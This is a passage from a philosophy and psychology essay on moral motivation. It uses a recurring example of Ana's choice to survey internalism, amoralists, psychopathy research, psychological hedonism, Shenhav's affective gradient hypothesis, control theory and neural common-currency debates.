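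Within those limits, the effect of wording has held up fairly well. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that researchers have replicated it many times in different contexts. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes* (2025), a study of GoFundMe appeals, suggests that the effect of moral language varies with a campaign's purpose, and that describing harm or injustice may attract more support in emergencies. But people who write about injustice often have different problems from those who don't, so donors may be responding to the problems rather than the language.

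Not all cooperation is moral in this sense, either. *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (2019) used a game in which each player can take a safe 25 cents or try to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 40 cents, but a player who cooperates alone gets only 5. The preregistered study attributed cooperation here mainly to a preference for the larger total payoff. Neither player has to give anything up if the other cooperates, so cooperation depends less on a moral motive.

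## Whether a moral judgement can move someone without a desire

The players who gave up two cents to take the "nice" option may have done so because they thought it was right. But they may also have wanted to do the right thing, in which case a desire moved them, as it does someone who buys an ice cream. Similarly, Ana judges that she ought to help and gets out of bed, and philosophers disagree about whether the judgement could have moved her without a desire.

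Three claims make the question hard. Each is plausible, but they can't all be true.

1. When Ana judges that she ought to help, she has a belief, which may be true or false.
2. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least a little.
3. Nobody is motivated without a desire, and no belief guarantees that its holder has a particular desire.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that some beliefs guarantee motivation, and claim 3 rules this out. Claim 2 is called motivational internalism, and claim 3 is the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) sorts the traditional positions by which claim each one rejects.

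| Position | Defender | Gives up | What gets Ana out of bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | A. J. Ayer | Moral judgements are beliefs | Her judgement, which is itself an attitude like a desire |
| Externalism | Philippa Foot | Moral judgements necessarily motivate | Her judgement and a desire she might have lacked |
| Anti-Humeanism | John McDowell | Beliefs cannot guarantee motivation | Her belief, either directly or by producing a desire |

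Non-cognitivists reason that if moral judgements always motivate and only desires can motivate, moral judgements must be something like desires. But Ana can wonder whether she still owes her colleague anything after he let her down twice, and later decide that her answer was wrong. Changing her mind in this way seems more like correcting a belief than losing a taste for something.

The Humean theory doesn't imply that people are selfish. Ana might want her neighbours to think well of her, or want to spare her colleague trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), one argument for the theory is that people with the same moral belief often differ in motivation. Two people may both think they have a duty to give to famine relief, but one writes a cheque and the other feels no inclination to give. Anti-Humeans reply that the second person may have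 other beliefs or stronger competing motives.

Humeans also appeal to direction of fit, arguing that no single state could both match the world and move a person to change it. Margaret Little answers that one state could do both if each role involved a different proposition. A good person's state of mind might be both a belief that her friend's suffering ought to end and a desire that it end. *Metaethics* (Finlay 2012) mentions the similar proposal that moral judgements are a third kind of attitude, with features of both beliefs and desires.

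Anti-Humeans often rely on how decisions seem to the people making them. Russ Shafer-Landau points out that someone who has resisted a temptation will usually say that he believed he was doing right, without mentioning a desire. He also describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds herself unmotivated, and drops out after a summer of carpentry. Her false belief about her desires seems to have led her to enrol. A Humean can reply that she did want to study law until she found out what it was like, or that she wanted to please her parents. We couldn't settle which explanation is right by asking her, since people can be wrong about their motives, like the volunteers who gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

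### When people change their moral views

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith based an argument for internalism on what happens when people change their minds about what is right. Suppose a lifelong libertarian loses an argument with a friend and concludes that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good person with a strong will, he will now be motivated to vote for them. Internalists can say that this motivation comes with the new judgement. Externalists have to add a desire, and his old desire to vote for the libertarians can't explain the new motivation. Smith thought they would have to attribute to him a standing desire to do whatever is right.

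He then objected that good people aren't motivated like this. "Ana wants to do what is right" can mean that she wants to get her colleague's wardrobe upstairs, which she also thinks is right. Philosophers call this a desire *de re*. It can also mean that she wants to do the right thing, whatever that is, and wants the wardrobe upstairs only for that reason, which is a desire *de dicto*. Smith says, in a passage quoted in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (Strandberg 2007), that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He calls caring only about doing right "a fetish or moral vice". One of his examples is a man who wants to save his wife rather than a stranger, but only because he believes it is right.

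Externalists can agree about the husband. David Copp pointed out that someone can want to do right and also care directly about other people. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added that a concern can begin with the desire to be moral and later continue without it. Ana might start visiting a sick neighbour because she thinks she should, and a month later keep visiting because she likes him.

The desire to do right can also be useful when other motives fail. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, describes a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and indifferent to his feelings. When she meets someone charming at a party, she resists an affair because she thinks it would be wrong and she wants to do right. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police because he thinks he must, knowing that his son will be executed. It would be strange to think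 less of the father because he had no direct desire to send his son to his death.

Strandberg argues that externalists often don't need this desire. For example, someone might refuse to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs, then start giving when she learns that they won't. She wanted to help people in need all along, and only her belief about what would help has changed. If she also changes her view of what makes acts right, say from making people self-reliant to helping them when they are in need, this explanation works only if she already cared about people in need. Strandberg thinks people often do already care, but that this can't always be assumed.

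Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, suggest that good people usually have several motives for doing what they think is right, such as kindness, respect and a wish to be able to justify themselves. This could also explain why some people sincerely say that they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated to be, since it can be hard to feel much for distant animals.

These replies seem good enough. Smith's charge applies to a person whose only moral motive is the desire to do right, and externalists don't have to describe good people that way. But the replies only defend externalism. To show that internalism is false, its opponents need an example of someone who makes a moral judgement and isn't moved by it at all.

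### The amoralist

Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Going to the lake wouldn't by itself make Ana an amoralist, because she might still have felt some pull towards helping.

Internalists usually say that an apparent amoralist is insincere or doesn't mean what other people mean by moral words. R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call wrong. For example, an unrepentant burglar who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that the judge considers it wrong.

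This is less convincing for people who used to be motivated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who works to help the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses her motivation, but still thinks she ought to carry on. She isn't depressed, and she presumably hasn't forgotten what "ought" means. An internalist might suspect that someone who thinks she has done enough no longer believes she has a duty. They could also say she is still motivated, but too weakly to notice. That is possible, but if even she can't detect the motivation, it is hard to see what evidence could count against internalism.

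Many internalists have therefore weakened the claim. Faraci and McPherson distinguish three versions:

- The judgement motivates anyone whose attitudes are coherent. A severely depressed person may fail to be moved, but he also struggles to do things that he thinks would make him feel better.
- The judgement motivates people in normal conditions, and others can make it without being moved only because there is a normal pattern for them to depart from.
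- The judgement need only motivate people in the community as a whole. A few members may not care what they "ought" to do, but if nobody ever had, the word wouldn't express a moral judgement.

Smith's own solution is of the first kind. He takes a moral judgement to be a belief about what everyone would want if they were fully rational. If Ana believes that a fully rational person in her place would want to help, but she has no desire to, her attitudes don't fit together. A rational Ana would have the desire, although it would still be a separate state from the belief. This removes the conflict between the three claims, because moral judgement now guarantees motivation only in people who are rational in this way. But it assumes that all fully rational people would want the same things, and Smith accepts that if they wouldn't, moral talk rests on a mistake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*,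 Smith (2024) says that his 1994 answer to whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### Brain damage and psychopathy

Some philosophers think real amoralists exist. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also leads to poor play in the Iowa card game. She said these patients reason normally about moral questions and reach the usual answers, but often fail to act on them. They also lack the usual skin responses to emotionally charged stimuli, which she took as evidence that they weren't motivated.

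Roskies thought weaker versions of internalism escaped this evidence only by becoming trivial. If being rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then the claim that moral judgements motivate rational people is almost empty. Faraci and McPherson have an answer to this, because coherence among a person's attitudes is a standard that people can understand independently. The evidence from the patients therefore counts mainly against the claim that moral judgements always motivate.

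Even there, the evidence about motivation is indirect, because a weak skin response to a disturbing photograph does not show that someone has no inclination to keep a promise. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, argue that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgements. They also raise the possibility that the patients lack moral concepts or use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

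In 2006, Michael Cholbi raised a different objection. He accepted that the patients understand moral concepts, reason normally and aren't motivated, but doubted that they hold the moral beliefs they report, because people can reason well from a supposition without believing it. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that suppositions of this kind wouldn't be enough. The patients can say whether selling people is wrong, which they couldn't do if they accepted only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is.

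Cholbi also argued that a person's feelings and actions are evidence of what she believes. Roskies objected that if a lack of motivation is enough to show that a patient has no moral belief, the argument assumes internalism. Cholbi also suggested that the patients' difficulty in understanding other people makes their reports about themselves unreliable. But the patients pass the standard test of understanding that someone else can have a false belief, although they fail a test about social blunders, which also requires them to recognise how others would feel.

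On Roskies's model, this part of the brain connects moral thinking to the systems for emotion and motivation. People need it to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, much as patients with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories but retain old ones. Moral beliefs would then usually motivate people because of this connection, which brain damage could break.

Later research makes the patients less clear examples. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* that the patients' moral judgement isn't wholly intact, since they were more willing than other people to regard attempted harm, even attempted murder, as permissible. They may still have ordinary moral beliefs about promises, but their general competence doesn't establish this. Many tests also ask about imaginary situations. Damasio described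 a patient who could list sensible responses to social problems but then said he still wouldn't know what to do. If he never reached the judgement "I ought to do this", internalism doesn't predict that he would be motivated.

Psychopaths may seem to be better examples, since they can often state moral rules while showing little concern about breaking them. Psychologists have tested whether they understand these rules as moral by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking in class wouldn't. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic offenders tended not to make this distinction. They said that breaking ordinary conventions would also be wrong even with permission, and may have said so to show how seriously they took rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 offenders to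 sort a set of acts, after telling them how many were moral violations. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts.

But an offender can sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think, so a good score doesn't rule out that he uses moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report other people's judgements. He may also answer badly because of what he wants the psychologist to believe. There is also evidence that psychopaths have trouble with practical reasoning, so an internalist who holds that moral judgements motivate people only if they reason coherently could say that psychopaths don't meet that condition.

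*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues instead that the whole dispute depends on an ambiguity between "thin" and "thick" belief. Roughly, a thin belief is taking something to be true, while a thick one also involves emotional or practical endorsement. A patient could then believe in the thin sense that he should keep a promise without believing it in the thick sense. That would settle what to call his state of mind, but it wouldn't explain what caused him to break the promise.

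### Huckleberry Finn

The amoralist makes a judgement without being moved by it. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, does something admirable while judging it wrong. He is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up thinking that helping a slave escape wrongs the owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. On the way he meets two armed men looking for runaways, and he finds he can't give Jim up. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, and afterwards feels that he has done wrong.

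Jonathan Bennett used this scene in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. The scene shows that a person can act well without judging that the act is right, and that someone who always followed his judgement might behave worse. It isn't a counterexample to internalism, because Huck's judgement does motivate him, at least enough that he gets into the canoe.

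This causes some trouble for Smith's view. Lillehammer notes that it implies people are irrational whenever their moral judgements don't move them, however bad those judgements are. On this view, a Huck who still thought he should report Jim but felt no inclination to do so would be less rational than Twain's Huck, which seems a strange criticism of him.

Philosophers also disagree about what moved Huck. If it was only a passing feeling, he was lucky that it led him to the right act. Nomy Arpaly argues that he had come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and that Jim's being such a person is also why betraying him would be wrong. On her view, Huck responded to a moral reason without recognising it as one. It is still unclear whether his concern for Jim is one of his values, since he disapproves of it.

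### A separate motive or a desire to do right?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder and colleagues argue from evidence about the brain that moral behaviour doesn't appear to be under the control of beliefs alone. This may not count against anti-Humeans, because many of them already accept that a desire precedes every normal action, as May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation*. They think a moral belief can produce that desire. Researchers would therefore need to find out whether the desire was there before the belief.

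Suppose Ana forgets the promise and finds it in her diary on Friday. She may have long wanted to keep her promises, and now she learns what she has to do to keep this one. Or realising that she ought to help may give her a new desire. In either case she wants to help by Saturday, at least in the broad sense in which any motivational state is a desire. It would be very difficult to show that no earlier desire could explain this, since she presumably also cares about her colleague and her reputation.

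Even if her moral commitment moves her only through a desire to do right, what that desire leads her to do depends on her moral beliefs, which isn't true of her desire to swim. So to predict what she will do, her friends need to know what she thinks is right. They also need to know how much this moves her, because the cases of the aid worker and the brain-damaged patients give some reason to think that a person can accept a duty without caring about it.

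## Attempts to reduce the four to one

If Ana's sense of duty moves her only through a desire to do right, one description of her motives may be enough. Some economists hold that everything people do expresses a preference. Other writers have tried to explain all motivation by feelings, goals, or a single quantity that the brain computes.

### Everything is preference

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Stubborn Attachments* that there is more to justice than satisfying people's preferences. Robin Hanson, also an economist, disagreed in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. If people's moral choices meet a few simple consistency conditions, those choices imply a ranking, which Hanson calls their moral preferences. If they don't, we can treat the choices as consistent preferences plus "avoidable error". Either way, Hanson concludes, people's moral preferences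 include all their moral values.

The first half of this argument is mathematically sound, since we can write any complete and transitive set of choices as a ranking. We can do this whether Ana chose from duty, greed or habit, and we can do it for a chess program too. We therefore learn little from the ranking about why someone chose as they did, which we would need to know to predict what they will do when circumstances change.

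The part about error is harder to accept. Suppose Ana chooses helping over the lake, the lake over bed, and, on a bad morning, bed over helping. If we count any one of these choices as a mistake, the other two give a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on which choice we count as the mistake.

| Choice counted as a mistake | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Bed over helping | Helping, the lake, bed |
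| The lake over bed | Bed, helping, the lake |
| Helping over the lake | The lake, bed, helping |

Her choices don't show which one was the mistake. A friend would probably say it was staying in bed, but only because he knows she takes promises seriously and would regret breaking one. He is relying on descriptions of her moral commitments and affect, which the ranking was supposed to replace.

Hanson has a better argument that the notation is useful. People often have to act without first agreeing on what is right. If each has a moral ranking, an economist can look for deals that give everyone more of what they morally want. For example, Ana might give more to charity if her flatmate stops cooking meat. This works when both are willing to trade, but some people think the offer itself is wrong. Some Israelis and Palestinians, for instance, became more hostile to a peace deal when it included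 money.

### Everything is pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and relief from discomfort. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) cites the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "but a kind of bargain". Batson and Shaw wrote in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) that psychologists had long assumed that all intentional action is self-interested in this way.

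1. Whenever people act intentionally, they do something they want to do.
2. Getting what they want gives them pleasure or relief.
3. So people do everything for the sake of pleasure or relief.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an act can have an effect that is not its purpose. Ana's car gives off heat whenever she drives it, but she doesn't drive to warm the street.

Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, made a deeper objection in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), which is that pleasure often depends on already wanting something else. Ana is pleased when the wardrobe reaches the flat because she wanted it there. If she had cared only about pleasure, its arrival would have given her none.

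Some pleasures, such as the unexpected smell of fresh bread, need no earlier desire. Elliott Sober also pointed out in "Hedonism and Butler's Stone" (1992) that the earlier desire could come from a desire for pleasure. Perhaps Ana came to care about her friends' furniture because helping friends has usually made her feel good. Butler's argument shows that people want things other than pleasure, but hedonists deny only that people want those things for their own sake.

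The American psychologist Daniel Batson looked for an experiment that could settle this. He proposed that empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need, produces a desire to help that person for their own sake. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that if people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can easily leave. If they want the other person's suffering to end, they should still help, because leaving would not end it.

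In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks. The participants could take the remaining shocks in her place. Some knew they could leave after watching two of the ten trials, while others would have to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers told participants that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own or very different.

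In a second experiment, the researchers gave every participant a placebo. They told some that it would make them feel uneasy and others that it would make them feel warm and sensitive. Participants who attributed their unease to the pill saw their reaction to Elaine as empathy, while those who attributed their warmth to the pill saw their reaction as distress. The table shows how many offered to take Elaine's place.

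| Experiment | Main reaction to Elaine | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Little empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First | Much empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second | Distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second | Empathy | 83% | 58% |

When leaving was easy, most people with little empathy left, but most of those with more empathy helped. Each percentage is based on only 11 or 12 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one student. But according to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments have used this design, and people with little empathy consistently helped less when they could easily leave.

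A hedonist can reply that someone who leaves the room may go on thinking about Elaine. Later experimenters therefore led some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person in need, and those who felt empathy still tended to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1997 that people help those like themselves because they see part of themselves in the other person. If so, they aren't helping purely for another person's sake. A hedonist can also suggest that participants wanted to avoid guilt or to feel proud, and testing each suggestion takes another experiment. Sober and David Sloan Wilson therefore argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that experiments of this kind can't refute hedonism. The experiments do make it unlikely that people help only to escape the distress of watching someone suffer.

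### Feelings as the only form of value

A newer theory also reduces motivation to feelings, but doesn't claim that people aim at pleasure. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav notes that psychologists can explain fairly well how someone pursues a goal, but not why she has that goal or when she will switch to another. Most theories combine feelings with a separate, "cold" estimate of value, and then have to explain where this estimate comes from and how people weigh it against their feelings. Shenhav argues instead that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour.

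At noon on Saturday, Ana might have several futures in mind: the sofa in the flat, her colleague struggling with it alone, the cold water of the lake, and how her back will feel tomorrow morning. On Shenhav's account, each future comes with a feeling, which is stronger when the future seems more vivid or likely but may still be too faint for her to notice. Each action open to her would make some of these futures more likely and others less likely. She does what improves the feelings she expects, even if she is thinking only about the sofa. Her "goal" is whatever these feelings together are moving her towards at the time.

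She doesn't need to convert the feelings into a single total either. One feeling can make her tighten her grip on the sofa while another makes her glance at her phone.

Shenhav makes several predictions:

- Even the coolest decision should involve some representation of how the outcomes would feel.
- Measures of people's feelings should predict their choices better than the objective size of the rewards does.
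- Whether someone resists temptation should depend on which feelings are strongest and most vivid, rather than on how strong her rational self is.
- People should put more effort into a task when the consequences of doing badly become more vivid, for example after a mistake.

The hypothesis would be less plausible if people or animals kept acting deliberately when the feelings they expected were absent or favoured a different action. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod seem to be an example. Shenhav could reply that staying away would have felt worse, because he counts frustrated craving among the feelings that can drive drug use. But this reply needs evidence, besides their return to the rod, that the rats were uncomfortable away from it.

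The people who said they would choose a job that made them less happy are a weaker counterexample. Shenhav points out that general questions about how people feel can miss the particular feelings they expect from each outcome. He recommends finding out which outcomes a person considers, how likely each seems, and how each would feel. If these answers repeatedly failed to predict choices, that would count against his view. Researchers would have to collect the answers before seeing the choices, because afterwards they could always find another feeling that fitted.

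Moral commitments are also difficult for the hypothesis. Shenhav excludes some habits from motivated behaviour and leaves open how far people can follow rules without affect. If Ana gets up because she promised and feels nothing about it, either the hypothesis is wrong about her or it doesn't apply to her.

People also differ in which feelings they want, such as excitement or calm. Shenhav suggests that this could reflect the experiences that come to mind most easily, or a separate setting that makes particular feelings more or less attractive. If such a setting exists, a feeling's effect on behaviour depends on something other than the feeling itself, so affect no longer seems to be the only source of value.

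### Everything is goal pursuit

Shenhav explains goals by feelings, but control theorists explain feelings by goals. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers argued that people work like thermostats with many levels, comparing what they perceive with a reference state and acting to reduce the difference. Some of the best evidence comes from tracking tasks, in which a person keeps a cursor on a target while a computer pushes it off course. Her hand movements closely mirror the pushes, even though she sees only the cursor. The movements look random to an observer who doesn't know what she is trying to keep constant.

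To extend this to all motivation, a control theorist must assume that all purposeful action closes a gap between how things are and a reference state, and that anything that moves people can be described as such a gap. For example, Ana's commitment could be the reference state "I keep my promises".

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier added an account of feelings in 1990. They proposed that people feel good when they are closing a gap faster than expected and bad when they are closing it more slowly than expected. This explains why Ana might be cheerful at ten with forty boxes to go and miserable at four with only three left, but it doesn't as easily explain why she enjoys the smell of bread.

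The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed a related theory called active inference, in which people "predict" that they will be warm and fed, and act to make the prediction come true. In the mathematics, an outcome is desirable if the person's model gives it a high probability in advance.

We can turn any utility function into such probabilities. Suppose Ana's utilities are 2 for helping, 1 for the lake and 0 for bed. We raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each utility, then divide each result by the sum of the three results.

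| Outcome | Utility | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| The lake | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Bed | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Active inference represents what people want as a probability distribution over outcomes. Taking logarithms of these probabilities recovers the differences between the outcomes' utilities, so this part of the theory is a utility function in another form. The theory also attributes to people a motive to gather information.

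These are not predictions in the ordinary sense either. Ana may know from experience that she will probably stay in bed, and this needn't change the 67 per cent. In this respect the figure behaves like a desire rather than a belief. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) cites work suggesting that theories of this kind still need a basic value signal that they can't reduce to prediction errors. He adds that researchers dispute whether such theories avoid representing value.

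"Goal" also loses its definite meaning if it covers every motive. Ana meets her duty not to steal even while she is asleep, and has no progress on it to check. Shenhav asks whether someone's current goal is to finish a task, to do it well, to be a team player or to avoid thinking about food, and complains that goal theories draw no clear boundaries between these. If we called all such motives reference states, we would still need other words to say whether Ana can finish with one, whether someone else could achieve it for her, and what she would accept in exchange for it.

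### One scale of value in the brain

The four kinds of motive may be combined in the brain, even if they differ in other ways. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain values every option on a single scale, called a common currency. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher defended this view in "The Root of All Value" (2012).

1. People choose between very different things, such as food, money and company.
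2. A single scale makes this manageable. With 100 goods, a brain would need 4,950 separate exchange rates to compare every pair, but only 100 values on one scale.
3. Activity in certain brain regions follows the value of many different kinds of goods.
4. So those regions probably represent value on a single scale.

The evidence for the third premise is extensive. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, although critical of the common currency, describes activity in the striatum and part of the frontal cortex that tracks the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity also tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at attractive faces.

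Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard described. The researchers could partly work out the value of the lotteries people heard from brain activity in the trials with pictures, and vice versa. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, found a similar signal for the value of both sights and sounds in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But in the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, separate areas tracked the value of each.

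In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values but doubt that it normally does so to make choices. Economists say that people choose *as if* they were comparing values, much as a good billiards player shoots as if he had worked out the geometry. Hayden and Niv argue that neuroscientists have too readily assumed that the brain actually does the calculation.

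One of their examples is a swarm of bees choosing a nest. About twenty features of a site matter, but a scout checks only three or four, rather badly, and returns to advertise the site. Scouts for different sites then compete for supporters until one site wins. A scientist watching the scouts would find that their signals correlate with how good the sites are, although no bee has worked out a site's overall value. Brain activity could likewise correlate with value without the brain computing it. The activity might reflect attention, or a plan to reach for something, since anything that affects choices will correlate with values that researchers infer from those choices.

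Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence. In an experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If the neurons represented the reward's own value, their response should have stayed the same. They might instead represent which of the two rewards the monkey prefers, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to one.

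Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals often learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal can learn to always take the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies don't reflect that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this idea. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one. Learning which option to take in each pair would explain this. Palminteri's group proposed instead that people do learn values, but measure them against the typical outcome for each pair.

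Sripada replies that learning what to do still requires a common scale. To learn which tendencies to strengthen, an animal has to add up the rewards that follow, which can include both food and safety. People also often choose by rules of thumb, such as comparing flats only on price. Sripada accepts that people who do this aren't comparing the flats by overall value, but he cites evidence that they select rules of thumb by learning how well each one works, taking into account the time and effort it requires.

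This is a good defence of the idea that value matters somewhere in the process, but it gives up much of the original claim, which was about what happens when someone compares two options. Ana could have learned long ago to keep her promises because that usually worked out well, and not compare any options on Saturday morning. Adding food to safety also assumes that each already has a weight on the same scale, which is part of what the theory was supposed to show.

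Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a single scale, they should respond to two 0.05 ml offers of juice together much as they do to one 0.10 ml offer. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

Other researchers have altered brain activity to test whether value signals affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered monkeys two juices, one after the other. In some trials, they passed a very weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex during the first or second offer. During the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, the current made their choices less consistent but didn't change how much of one juice they would accept in place of the other. During the first offer, the current did not make their choices less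 consistent. The researchers concluded that this region helps compare values. Their earlier work with stronger currents had suggested that it also represents those values.

Experiments on rats are less favourable. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the result in its title, and Miller, Botvinick and Brody argue in *Value Representations in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Learning, not Choice* that the value signals in this region are used for learning instead. The species and tasks differ, so these results don't directly contradict the work on monkeys. But the monkeys chose only between juices, so that work is weak evidence about how a person weighs going for a swim against keeping a promise.

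In *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024) asked whether everyone makes such comparisons in the same way. They scanned 35 people who chose, for example, between €3 today and €5 in 90 days. Someone might work out what each option is worth to her and compare the two values. If waiting 90 days roughly halves the value of money to her, the €5 is worth about €2.60, and she takes the €3. Or she might compare the options one feature at a time, weighing the extra €2 against the 90-day wait.

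Comparing features predicted 80 per cent of these choices, and comparing whole options predicted 76 per cent. When people chose between keeping money and sharing it, the two methods did about equally well. Across the whole group, neither method explained activity in the striatum better than the other, but the method that better explained a person's choices also tended to better explain her brain activity, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.44 in the two tasks.

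The researchers also reanalysed data from 56 people who had taken a drug that blocks dopamine. Under the drug, people relied less on the method they used most under a placebo. Without a second placebo session, the researchers couldn't fully rule out that this happened only because people with extreme scores on one occasion tend to have more ordinary scores on the next.

These findings count against the assumption that activity in the striatum always represents the overall value of each option. They are less of a problem for the general idea of a common currency, because a person weighing €2 against 90 days still has to weight money and time in a way that lets her compare them. Sripada makes this point about similar models.

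### One notation, one mechanism, one kind of reason

People who say that everything is really preference, or really feeling, may be making any of three claims. One is that a single notation, such as a ranking, can represent all of a person's choices. Another is that a single mechanism produces them. The third is that there is only one kind of reason for doing anything, for example that it would bring pleasure.

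People can easily mistake a way of describing choices for the mechanism that produces them. *Representations of Value in the Brain* begins with the economists' axiom that people compare options on a single scale, and says that, if the axiom holds, we should expect to find value represented somewhere in the nervous system. But the axiom could hold for the choices of a swarm of bees, even though no individual bee has such a scale.

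A single mechanism can also drive choice without a single ranking. In an example that Sripada discusses, people are about equally likely to choose a job candidate with a good personality and one with a good work ethic. When a third candidate who closely resembles the first is added, those two split their support, and the hard worker keeps about half the choices. Sripada explains this by a single process that adds up advantages on one scale while attention moves between personality and work ethic. A fixed ranking of the candidates, even one that allows for random slips, does not easily explain why the third candidate takes support almost entirely from the first.

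Neither claim settles what reasons people have. Even if neuroscientists found that Ana's promise and her love of swimming both affected the same signal in her brain, her reason for helping would still be that she promised. Her colleague could remove that reason by releasing her from the promise, but he couldn't remove her love of swimming that way.

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias uses the ranking implied by people's choices to define what is good, which treats the ranking as a source of reasons and not only as a notation for choices. One reader asked whether people can be wrong about the good even when they deliberate most carefully, like those who chose to live in crowded, unsanitary cities during the plague. If they can, their ranking shows only what they believed was good. Similarly, Ana would say that she ranks helping first because she promised. It would be odd for her to say that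 the promise matters because she ranks helping first.

Psychological hedonism is a claim about what people ultimately aim at, so Batson's experiments are relevant to it. But someone could accept that people often act for the sake of others and still think that pleasure is the only thing worth aiming at. To argue with that person, we would need to discuss what is good about a kept promise or a friend's relief, and more experiments like Batson's wouldn't help.

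## Valuing something: accounts that combine desire, feeling and judgement

Ana may still be drawn to her neighbour's cigarette, but she would deny that she values cigarettes, and most people would believe her. So valuing something requires more than being drawn to it, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what else it requires. Many now think valuing requires several attitudes together, and that no preference, goal, moral commitment or feeling is enough by itself.

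### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached the problem through free will. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes three people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. When it is a desire for a particular desire to lead to action, he calls it a second-order volition. If the unwilling addict takes the drug because of his craving, he can say that the craving moved him against his will, although it was his own desire. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

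The philosopher David Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. He couldn't define it as believing that the thing is valuable, because his account in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) already explained value in terms of valuing: something is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On Lewis's definition, the unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, because he wishes he didn't want it. He does value sobriety, because he wants to want it even on days when he feels no desire for it.

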